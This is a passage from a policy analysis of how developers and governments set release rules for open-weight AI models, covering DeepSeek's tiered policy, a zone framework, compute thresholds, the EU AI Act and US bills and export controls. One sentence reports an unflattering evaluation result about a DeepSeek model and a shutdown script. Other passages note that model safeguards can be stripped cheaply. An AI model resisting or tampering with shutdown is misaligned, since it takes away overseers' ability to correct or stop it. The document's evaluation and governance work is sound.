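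An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this and has to approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. Its members come from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models separate from those that manage releases. It promises to publish a statement with each model that it has completed the assessment, along with a summary of the results and the reasons for release.

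DeepSeek can do much less once a model is published. It will follow public reports and research about its models and take feedback from users. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licences and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which in its standard form allows almost any use, and terms of use would not deter a ransomware gang.

On 4 December, 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, though others had saved copies. The reason is unclear, and DeepSeek may still be applying the rules internally. Customers and governments can rely less on a policy that its author can withdraw overnight.

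### Zones that depend on society's defences

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026, a few weeks before DeepSeek's policy. They assess four things together. The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what supervision. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm through it, including careless users and flaws in the model itself. The enabling capability is the most that a well-resourced group could get the model to do after altering it. Societal resilience is how much harm a society can withstand and recover from.

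A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors create more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no numerical limit for any of the four factors and want assessors to judge them together.

Tse and colleagues say the limit on a model's ability should be lower for an open release than for a closed one. Suppose a company tolerates a score of 60 on a hacking test for a hosted model because its filters and account checks stop most misuse. An open release removes those protections, so the company might have to set the limit at 45. Both numbers are invented, and Tse and colleagues do not say how large the difference should be. They think developers may be able to raise the limit over time if outside users help to find and fix dangers.

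The assessment puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and collects feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protections by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, admits vetted users or offers a hosted service while it evaluates the weights |
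| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can keep a model there for years behind customer checks and filters. For an open developer, yellow mostly means not publishing the weights to everyone yet. Tse and colleagues also accept controlled downloads for approved users, which preserve some benefits of openness, though any of those users could leak the weights.

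Developers should repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, training methods or tools, or how they release it. Without this rule, a company could test a model that only answers questions, then publish one that also operates a computer.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI had tried a staged release of GLM-5.3 about three months before the framework appeared. Because the model could help attackers as well as defenders, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through an API. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations. This is essentially the company's own account, since Z.AI staff helped write the framework.

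GLM-5.3 is a weak test of whether a company will hold back a model, because its publication date was already public when the partners began their two weeks of early access. The company may have been willing to postpone, but Tse and colleagues do not say which test result would have made it do so.

They present the release as an example of good practice without assigning the model a zone. To count as green, GLM-5.3 would have needed to pose an acceptable risk even with its safeguards removed. A developer can learn more about a model from two weeks of testing, but the testing does little to make the model safer. If GLM-5.3 was a yellow-zone model before those two weeks, it probably still was afterwards.

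The stages did give defenders a head start, and they allowed Z.AI to cancel the release if its partners found something alarming. A developer could get more from a staged release by announcing the conditions for each stage and leaving the date open.

### One model under both schemes

Overall rankings can hide a model's most dangerous ability. Suppose a company has a model that ranks below the leading closed models overall but is better than them at hacking. Each score in this invented example runs from 0 to 100.

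| Risk area | Best open model | Leading closed model | New model | DeepSeek's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 60 | 63 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 70 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 65 | 48 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 50 | 25 | L1 |

Under DeepSeek's rules, the hacking score determines whether the company may publish a model's weights. If the red-line analysis finds that a criminal group could use the model to attack hospitals, and that the risk leaves no safety margin, the company is not allowed to publish them. It could still offer the model on its own website if filters and monitoring made that safe enough, because the hosted service needs separate approval.

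The company could also try to remove the model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming, then test it again. Publishing an older, weaker version might be easier.

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI applies only to models that approach or match the frontier in at least one risk area, which includes this model. Because the model is better at hacking than closed models, Tse and colleagues would want the most intensive testing and an outside audit. The testers would fine-tune it for attacks, which might raise its score from 63 to 70. They would then consider who could afford to run it and how quickly the likely victims install updates.

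If the model crossed the red line for cyberattacks, the company would suspend the release. Otherwise the model would probably fall in the yellow zone, where security firms could use it to find flaws while the weights stayed private. Under both schemes, nobody outside a vetted group gets the weights at first, but the schemes differ in what could later change that decision.

### Tiers that rise as rivals publish

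The new model could drop from L3 to L1 without any change to the model itself.

| Month | Best open model at hacking | Leading closed model | Tier of the new model, which scores 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40 | 60 | L3 |
| September | 45 | 80 | L2 |
| December | 65 | 85 | L1 |

By December, the company could publish the weights after an ordinary assessment, even if hospitals were no better protected than in March. In the other scheme, the move from yellow to green would depend partly on whether defences had improved. However, that scheme applies lighter checks to models well below the closed frontier, which creates a weaker form of the same problem.

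A good argument for letting the tiers move is that by December criminals can download a rival's model that is slightly better at hacking, so withholding this one would protect few people. But every other developer can use that argument too, and small additions to risk accumulate as a result. DeepSeek requires its staff to estimate a model's cumulative contribution to risk, and says it will not release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Those checks might catch the problem, but DeepSeek can skip the red-line analysis, the step most likely to find it, for an L1 model. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring the analysis for every model above a set level of ability, whatever its rivals have published.

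A model's tier also depends on which rivals the company chooses and how it tests them. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. On that test alone, GLM-5.3 would be L3 if Opus were the leading closed model and L2 if Mythos Preview were. Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a Chinese developer might not have been able to test it. Small differences may also be due to chance, so a model near the boundary could change tier on a repeat test.

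### Rules that Western developers have published

Western companies that publish weights have mostly relied on rules they wrote for all their advanced models, and they revise these rules often. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines the levels by the harm a model could make possible rather than by rival models' scores, and requires safeguards before the company releases a model at the High level. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against the High level.

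Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was stricter on paper. The company said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and would stop developing one that could uniquely enable such an attack. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledged in a later framework that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped.

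The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs dangerous capability levels with security measures against theft of model weights. These measures indirectly limit open release, because a company can hardly publish weights that it needs to protect from theft. Mistral, Google and OpenAI signed the European Union's code of practice in 2025, which commits them to keep a written safety framework for their most capable models, but Meta declined to sign.

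Levels defined by harm avoid the drift in DeepSeek's tiers, since a model that could help someone build a weapon stays above the threshold whatever rivals do. But in the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

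### Judgement that outsiders cannot check

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 程 asks how anyone would put a number on the margin. Two committees could examine the same model, reach opposite decisions and both say they had followed the policy.

Fixed limits also have problems. If a company may publish any model that scores below 50 on a hacking test, it has a reason to train one that scores 49, even if that model is dangerous in ways the test does not cover. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Experts can notice an odd result or a new kind of attack that the rule's writers did not anticipate. A company could keep this expert judgment and still make its decisions easier to check by publishing limits that its committee may tighten but not relax.

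Publishing the weights makes part of the assessment easier to verify. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat DeepSeek's tests without filters and compare the results with its published summary. This might discourage the company from exaggerating, since a university could expose a false result within weeks. But by then the weights would already be public, and outsiders would still not know how the committee had judged the evidence.

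An audit before release would help more. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open models need full access to the weights and the model's internal activity, because attackers will have it too. DeepSeek has shown some willingness to let outsiders examine its models. It commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation, and Concordia AI published the unflattering result about the shutdown script. But the model's version number, 0813, suggests that it dates from August, and the evaluation came out on 25 November, when it could only inform the next release.

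Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, and it wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI. This gives it unusual expertise, but it also means one organisation is helping to set the standard, advising one developer and examining another. If its own red lines turned out to be too loose, it would face an awkward choice about whether to say so. Developers could reduce this problem by letting several auditors work independently and publish their findings without asking permission.

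### Holding back while rivals publish

A company that follows its own rules may lose customers to one that has none. 刘 doubts that voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. To see what would make a purely profit-seeking company keep such a promise, let g be what it would gain by publishing a model that its rules forbid, c the cost to it if outsiders found out, and d the chance that they would. The company keeps its promise if

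$$d \times c > g$$

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by publishing a model in breach of its own release rules, and would lose $200 million in contracts and reputation if outsiders found out. It keeps to the rules only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If a rival is about to publish a similar model and take its customers, the gain might rise to $90 million, and the chance would have to be above 45%. Audits raise the chance of discovery, but they may not be enough if the developer would lose little from being found out, for example because most users care more about getting a good free model than about how its developer approved it.

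刘 reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic, also for safety, delayed training its next model from November to January. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they can keep earning money from existing products during a delay. An open developer with a popular hosted service, such as DeepSeek, can also keep earning money if it withholds its best weights. However, the hosted service would not help a hospital that needs to run the model on its own machines.

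Shared thresholds reduce what a developer gains by breaking a promise, because its rivals have to hold back as well. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel's urgent call for such thresholds. China's open developers already have part of a common standard, since DeepSeek and Z.AI both draw their red lines from the same framework. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models.

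Developers with the same red lines could still make different release decisions. DeepSeek's committee might see a safety margin where Z.AI's staff see none, so the companies would also need common tests and a way to resolve disagreements. Their agreement would have to include Moonshot, which publishes the strongest open model, and American publishers such as Amazon and Reflection. Any of them could still leave the agreement when it had a model good enough to win customers from the rest, unless a contract or a law made leaving expensive.

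## How governments set thresholds, exemptions and triggers

A law can hold every developer in a country to the same release rules, but legislators know even less than developers about what the next model will do. Legislators can tie duties to something they can already observe, such as the amount of computing used in training. They can also agree now on how they will respond to what they learn later.

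### Monitoring with triggers

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) sets out the fullest American plan for responding to risks later. NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and either leaving them alone or promoting them. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

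NTIA feared that a ban on publishing model weights would stop much of the research that could settle the question and push talent and investment abroad. A ban would also do little about models published in other countries. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. NTIA added that people were making sexual images of children with models far smaller than those covered by Biden's order, so a restriction on large models would not have addressed this existing harm.

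Under NTIA's plan, officials keep a list of early-warning indicators for each risk, with a threshold set in advance for each indicator and a set of possible responses. They collect evidence and consider acting when it crosses a threshold. In an appendix, NTIA gives the example of a model that helps more people build a weapon. Officials track how much training a person needs to build the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. They can then restrict open weights, access to closed models, or the materials, or control the data that customers use to fine-tune closed models.

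| Source of the materials | Average adult or hobbyist could build it | Master's degree needed | Doctorate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light rules | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
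| Specialist supplier, strict rules | Models | No action | No action |

Suppose testers find that someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials from a supplier that faces no legal limits. If the government then strictly regulates suppliers, the case moves to the bottom row of the table and the models can stay available. NTIA offered these thresholds only as an illustration, but they show that a model's ability alone is a poor trigger for restrictions.

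Speed matters too, because restricting weights works best before an open model has the dangerous ability. NTIA therefore wanted officials to test leading closed models and measure the "policymaking runway", its name for the capability lag. If officials need T months to detect an ability and enforce a restriction, and open models lag by L months, the trigger works only if

$$T < L$$

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. The US government took nine months to get from President Biden's executive order to NTIA's report, which only gave advice, so Congress would have to grant the necessary powers in advance.

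Taxpayers bear most of the cost of monitoring, though audits and disclosures also take up companies' time and burden small firms most. If the danger never appears, the government can stop monitoring, having lost only the money. But an open model could gain a dangerous ability without warning, and officials would then have missed their best chance to keep it from spreading. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

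President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Some of the monitoring continues at CAISI, which measures how far open models lag, but these measurements would act as a trigger only if they were tied to a response. The closest thing to a trigger today is a classified threshold that reportedly does not apply to open models.

### Compute thresholds

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer can estimate how much computing the training will take. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly

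$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 operations. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, which California later adopted in SB 53 and New York in its RAISE Act.

Governments chose compute because more of it usually produces a more capable model, and because companies have to plan how much they will use before they pay for it. The EU's threshold was close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, the strongest model when negotiators settled the text. Biden's threshold was higher than the compute used for any model known at the time, so it was aimed at the next generation. Almost every university and start-up fell below both thresholds.

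Applying the formula to two open models, with figures their developers published, and to one invented model shows where the lines fall.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below both lines |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above the EU's line only |
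| Invented model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above both lines |

Thresholds based on training compute can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek reported higher scores for it on most of the tests it ran on both. NTIA had already seen a similar problem with parameter counts. Biden's order covered models with "tens of billions" of parameters, but within months Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion, beat its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Some biological design tools also fall below that threshold, with only a few hundred million parameters.

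If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{3^t}$$

after t years. It drops below 10^25 in about two years and one month, so a fixed line covers fewer and fewer of the models that have the ability.

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, further weakens compute thresholds. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter used. If a rival collects 100 billion tokens of answers from a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token, generating them takes about 10^23 operations. That is a thousandth of the 10^26 that might have gone into training the original, so counting the answers towards the rival's total would barely change it. A regulator could count the original's training as well, but the rival may not know that figure,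 and the rule could also catch the many harmless models that learn from larger ones.

Compute is still an easy first filter to apply, because developers already have the figures. NTIA thought governments should use it that way, alongside tested abilities, training data and the number of people who use a model. Legislators can later move a badly placed threshold, but a dangerous model that a developer has already published below it will remain in circulation.

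State laws use both compute and revenue as thresholds. California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the federal Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, has a general revenue threshold of $50 million. A revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it measures their ability to pay for compliance rather than the danger of their models, and a company that gives away a frontier model may earn very little from it.

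CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. This requirement works for open models because a developer can describe its tests before release. Reporting incidents after release is harder when the developer cannot see how people use the model. The federal draft would make reporting somewhat easier because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, an event could count as a critical safety incident before anyone had been harmed. The developer could then report a dangerous ability that outside testers found in the published weights.

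### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators, writing a separate guide for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that require large users to sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would therefore probably not qualify.

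An open model loses its exemption under the EU AI Act if it poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers a systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 falls below it and would face these duties only if the Commission designated it.

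This design is better than exempting every open model, because the relief goes mainly to small publishers and ends when a model poses greater risks. But if a model below the threshold is dangerous, regulators have to notice before its developer publishes it. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the voluntary code that accompanies the Act also allows for open developers' difficulty in monitoring misuse, and puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on a model.

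The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act also lets it order a recall. For an open model, such an order could only stop the developer and law-abiding hosts from offering the weights in Europe. Models that reached the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

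Developers pay for the tests required for systemic-risk models. If the Commission overestimates a danger, some of them may keep their models out of Europe, and a European hospital could lose a useful tool. The Commission can lift the duties later, but those developers may not return.

### Testing before release

In the United States, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, provides for voluntary federal testing of some models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

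The order also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get easier access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures help against any attacker, including one whose model did not go through the tests.

Officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three anonymous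 people who said it excludes all open-weight models. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed what the framework covers among the questions outsiders could not settle.

There are reasonable arguments for exempting American open models. These models trail the best closed ones, so testing the closed models gives some warning of what open ones will be able to do later. Small laboratories cannot easily follow rules they are not allowed to read. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out when officials previewed the framework. If American open developers had to wait while Chinese ones did not, some customers would choose a Chinese model.

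But most of these arguments concern models that would fall below the NSA's threshold, so the framework would not cover them even without the exemption. The exemption matters only for American open models above the threshold, where a month of testing is most valuable. Waiting is also more valuable for an open model because its release can't be undone.

A better argument for an exemption is that it gives developers certainty. Ramkumar reported that even closed developers and the White House might disagree about which models count as state of the art. However, the order already lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies. The government could extend this option to open developers, publish as much of the threshold as it safely can, and exempt only models below the threshold.

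The Center for American Progress disputes that the tests are voluntary in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July. If the Center is right, the exemption protects open developers from political pressure with no clear legal limits. That is a stronger argument for the exemption than the claim that open models need no testing. The Center wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever a president restricts a model, including an open one.

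The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. They include Meta and Nvidia, which have published model weights, but it is unclear whether the accord applies to open releases.

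### Approval and emergency powers

Congress could make testing compulsory, but none of its main proposals had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table's last column is inferred from the proposals' main provisions.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Likely effect on open weights |
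|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports for large developers | Large publishers would need an audit, but small ones might not |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Weights would stay private until the regulator approved them |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties and emergency powers | The government would have to act before publication |

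Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It grew out of the oversight provisions of the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill, as first introduced, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. In a statement supporting the bill, published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom favours a competitive market of private verifiers. But verifiers that compete for developers' business may have a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

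Requiring approval before release, as in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, gives the government the most control but also requires it to know the most. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If an agency could test three models at a time and each test took a month, it could test 36 a year. That would probably be enough for the frontier developers' models but not for the hundreds of thousands of modified models on Hugging Face.

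Legislators would therefore have to decide when a modified model needs new approval. If every change counted, a clinic would need permission to fine-tune a model on its own notes. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold excludes both the clinic and anyone who removes GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $1,200.

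Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not mention open weights. Officials could make American websites and hosts remove an open model, but copies might already have spread. To prevent that, officials would have to use the power before publication, when an immediate danger is hardest to show.

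The same problem affects the House bill described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

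A damage threshold makes a rule more predictable, but it is incomplete without a probability. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that would cause $50 billion in damage. The model would exceed a $1 billion limit if officials counted the possible damage, but fall well below it if they counted the expected damage, which is $50 million.

Federal law could also stop states from trying other approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block models, and override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concludes that it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. By contrast, Jacobs describes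 the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states could add to. A single national rule is cheaper for companies to follow, but if Congress gets it wrong, no state will have tested an alternative.

Requiring approval burdens developers mainly through delay, which hurts a start-up more than a company with other products to sell. If officials refuse a harmless model, they can approve it later, although its developer may have run out of money by then. If they approve a dangerous one by mistake, they cannot recall it once its weights have been released.

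### Liability and safe harbours

Liability requires the government to know less in advance, because courts judge each case after the harm has occurred. Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits cases where a company's agent breaks into another company's system. If the agent runs on an open model that somebody else has fine-tuned, a court would also have to decide whether the developer, the person who changed the model or the operator was at fault.

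California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers liable when their models "caused or materially enabled" critical harms (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill would also have required them to be able to shut their models down completely, which worried open-source developers because they could not shut down other people's copies. A fairer standard would judge what developers did before publication, such as whether they tested how dangerous the model became with its safeguards removed.

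Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the opposite approach in the RISE Act of 2025. It would have protected developers from liability if they published documents explaining what their models could do and how they should behave, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. A university could afford to write such documents, so the protection would encourage open releases. But a developer could also describe a dangerous model accurately and then publish it with little fear of being sued. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the threat of liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, would give force to a developer's other duties.

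Developers and their insurers may give up on open releases if liability is too strict, but victims are left to bear their own losses if it is too weak. Congress can change the standard for future cases, but the change may come too late to compensate people already harmed under a weak one.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving leading American developers the antitrust safe harbour they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently voluntary and irregular, which makes it hard for customers to plan around them.

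In the earlier invented example, a company whose customers all left for a free equivalent needed ten months between the closed launch and the open release to recover its costs. A shorter delay would leave it with a loss. A longer delay would also give defenders more time, but the open model would be less useful by the time it was released.

The plan would help the many companies that host open models but would also let the largest developers work together more closely. Regulators would need to know enough about this cooperation to stop it from becoming an agreement on prices or launch dates. A fixed schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators to pass each model. Congress could repeal the safe harbour if it failed.

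### Public support

Governments can fund open models as well as regulate them. NTIA suggested subsidies and pointed to a national programme that would give researchers shared computing power. Public money already helps fund some fully open models, including the Swiss one. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by Ai2, the developer of OLMo.

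The White House has been less consistent about whether open models are a priority. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House strategy published in August 2026 listed 15 critical technology areas but never mentioned open weights. The strategy's lists are not meant to be comprehensive, and the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI. A writer for Just Security argues that export controls can delay competitors but do not produce scientific breakthroughs or build new industries, and sees the same weakness in proposals to restrict American open releases. This is a fair argument for funding open models, but a government can fund some and still test the most dangerous ones.

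Officials who fund models need to know less about future dangers than officials who approve them, but they must choose which projects deserve the money. If they choose badly, taxpayers pay for a model that few people use. Officials can end the funding at any time, but small laboratories that depend on it might then close.

Funding also lets governments ask for things that would be hard to require by law. A government could give a laboratory computing time on condition that it publish its training data and code, which most companies keep private. Another condition could be that the laboratory test its model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. But a laboratory could refuse and look for money elsewhere, so these conditions would not stop a well-funded developer from publishing a dangerous model.

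In the table, reversibility refers to the government's measure, because none of these measures can bring back published weights.

| Measure | Innovation | Competition | Security | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with triggers | Leaves open release unrestricted until a trigger | Audits weigh most on small firms | Works only if officials act within the capability lag | High, apart from the money spent |
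| Compute threshold | Spares most universities and start-ups | Puts the duties on companies that can afford large training runs | Misses efficient, distilled and specialised models | High, though the line needs regular updates |
| Exemption for open-source models (EU) | Saves small publishers paperwork | Helps newcomers below the systemic-risk line | Depends on spotting dangerous models below the line | Moderate, since developers come to rely on it |
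| Voluntary testing, with open models exempt (US) | Spares open developers a wait of up to a month | Secret rules favour companies that have seen them | Could miss an open model at the frontier | High |
| Approval before release | Delays releases and may discourage some | Favours companies that can afford to wait | Strongest control over domestic releases, if testers can keep up | Moderate, since start-ups may not survive a refusal |
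| Liability | Leaves releases free but can frighten off developers | Favours companies that can pay for insurance | Weak when victims cannot identify a developer able to pay | Moderate, since past victims may stay uncompensated |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Gives users a steady supply of open models | Helps hosts but brings the largest developers closer together | Depends on evaluators who can resist the schedule | Moderate, since users come to rely on the schedule |
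| Public support | Pays for models, data and code that companies would not publish | Helps laboratories that cannot afford training | Can require tests, but only from those who take the money | High, though funded laboratories may close |

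## Border controls and rivalry between the United States and China

A government can enforce its rules on open models only against developers, hosts and users within its reach. If the US government bans an American company from publishing a dangerous model, a Chinese company may publish a similar one, which people in the United States can download. The ban then delays the danger only until the Chinese company catches up.

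In an invented example, three developers each plan to publish a model with the same hacking ability as soon as it is ready. A Chinese developer is ready in March, an American one in May and a European one the following January.

| Who bans publication | First release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | March, from China | None |
| United States only | March, from China | None |
| China only | May, from the United States | 2 months |
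| Both | January, from Europe | 10 months |

The American ban achieves nothing here because a Chinese developer is ahead. This is similar to the situation in December 2026, when Moonshot publishes the strongest open-weight model. Two bans together gain much more time than their separate effects would suggest, although a European developer with no rivals left might hurry.

One country's restriction works better when nobody elsewhere is close to developing the same capability. It can also work if the country controls something that foreign developers need, such as chips, or if the aim is to change what law-abiding companies use. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

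Khawam's opening example shows how much easier it is to control a closed model than an open one. A June order required a licence to export Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so the models went offline. A similar order to Moonshot could not take offline the copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines.

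### How the dispute escalated in July 2026

Chinese officials were discussing limits before K3 appeared. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes private talks since June between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

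Moonshot announced its K3 model on 16 July. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI was surprised that Beijing still let a company publish the weights of such a capable model. The day after Moonshot's announcement, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and sharing at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed up there as founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created to help developing countries gain access to AI.

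Xi's speech and the ministry's private talks are compatible if Beijing wants most models to spread abroad but not the most dangerous ones.

US officials looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report of 20 July that they were considering purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also examined adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

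Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. He also accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

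Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights three days later anyway. After that, sanctions could only hurt Moonshot's business and delay its later models.

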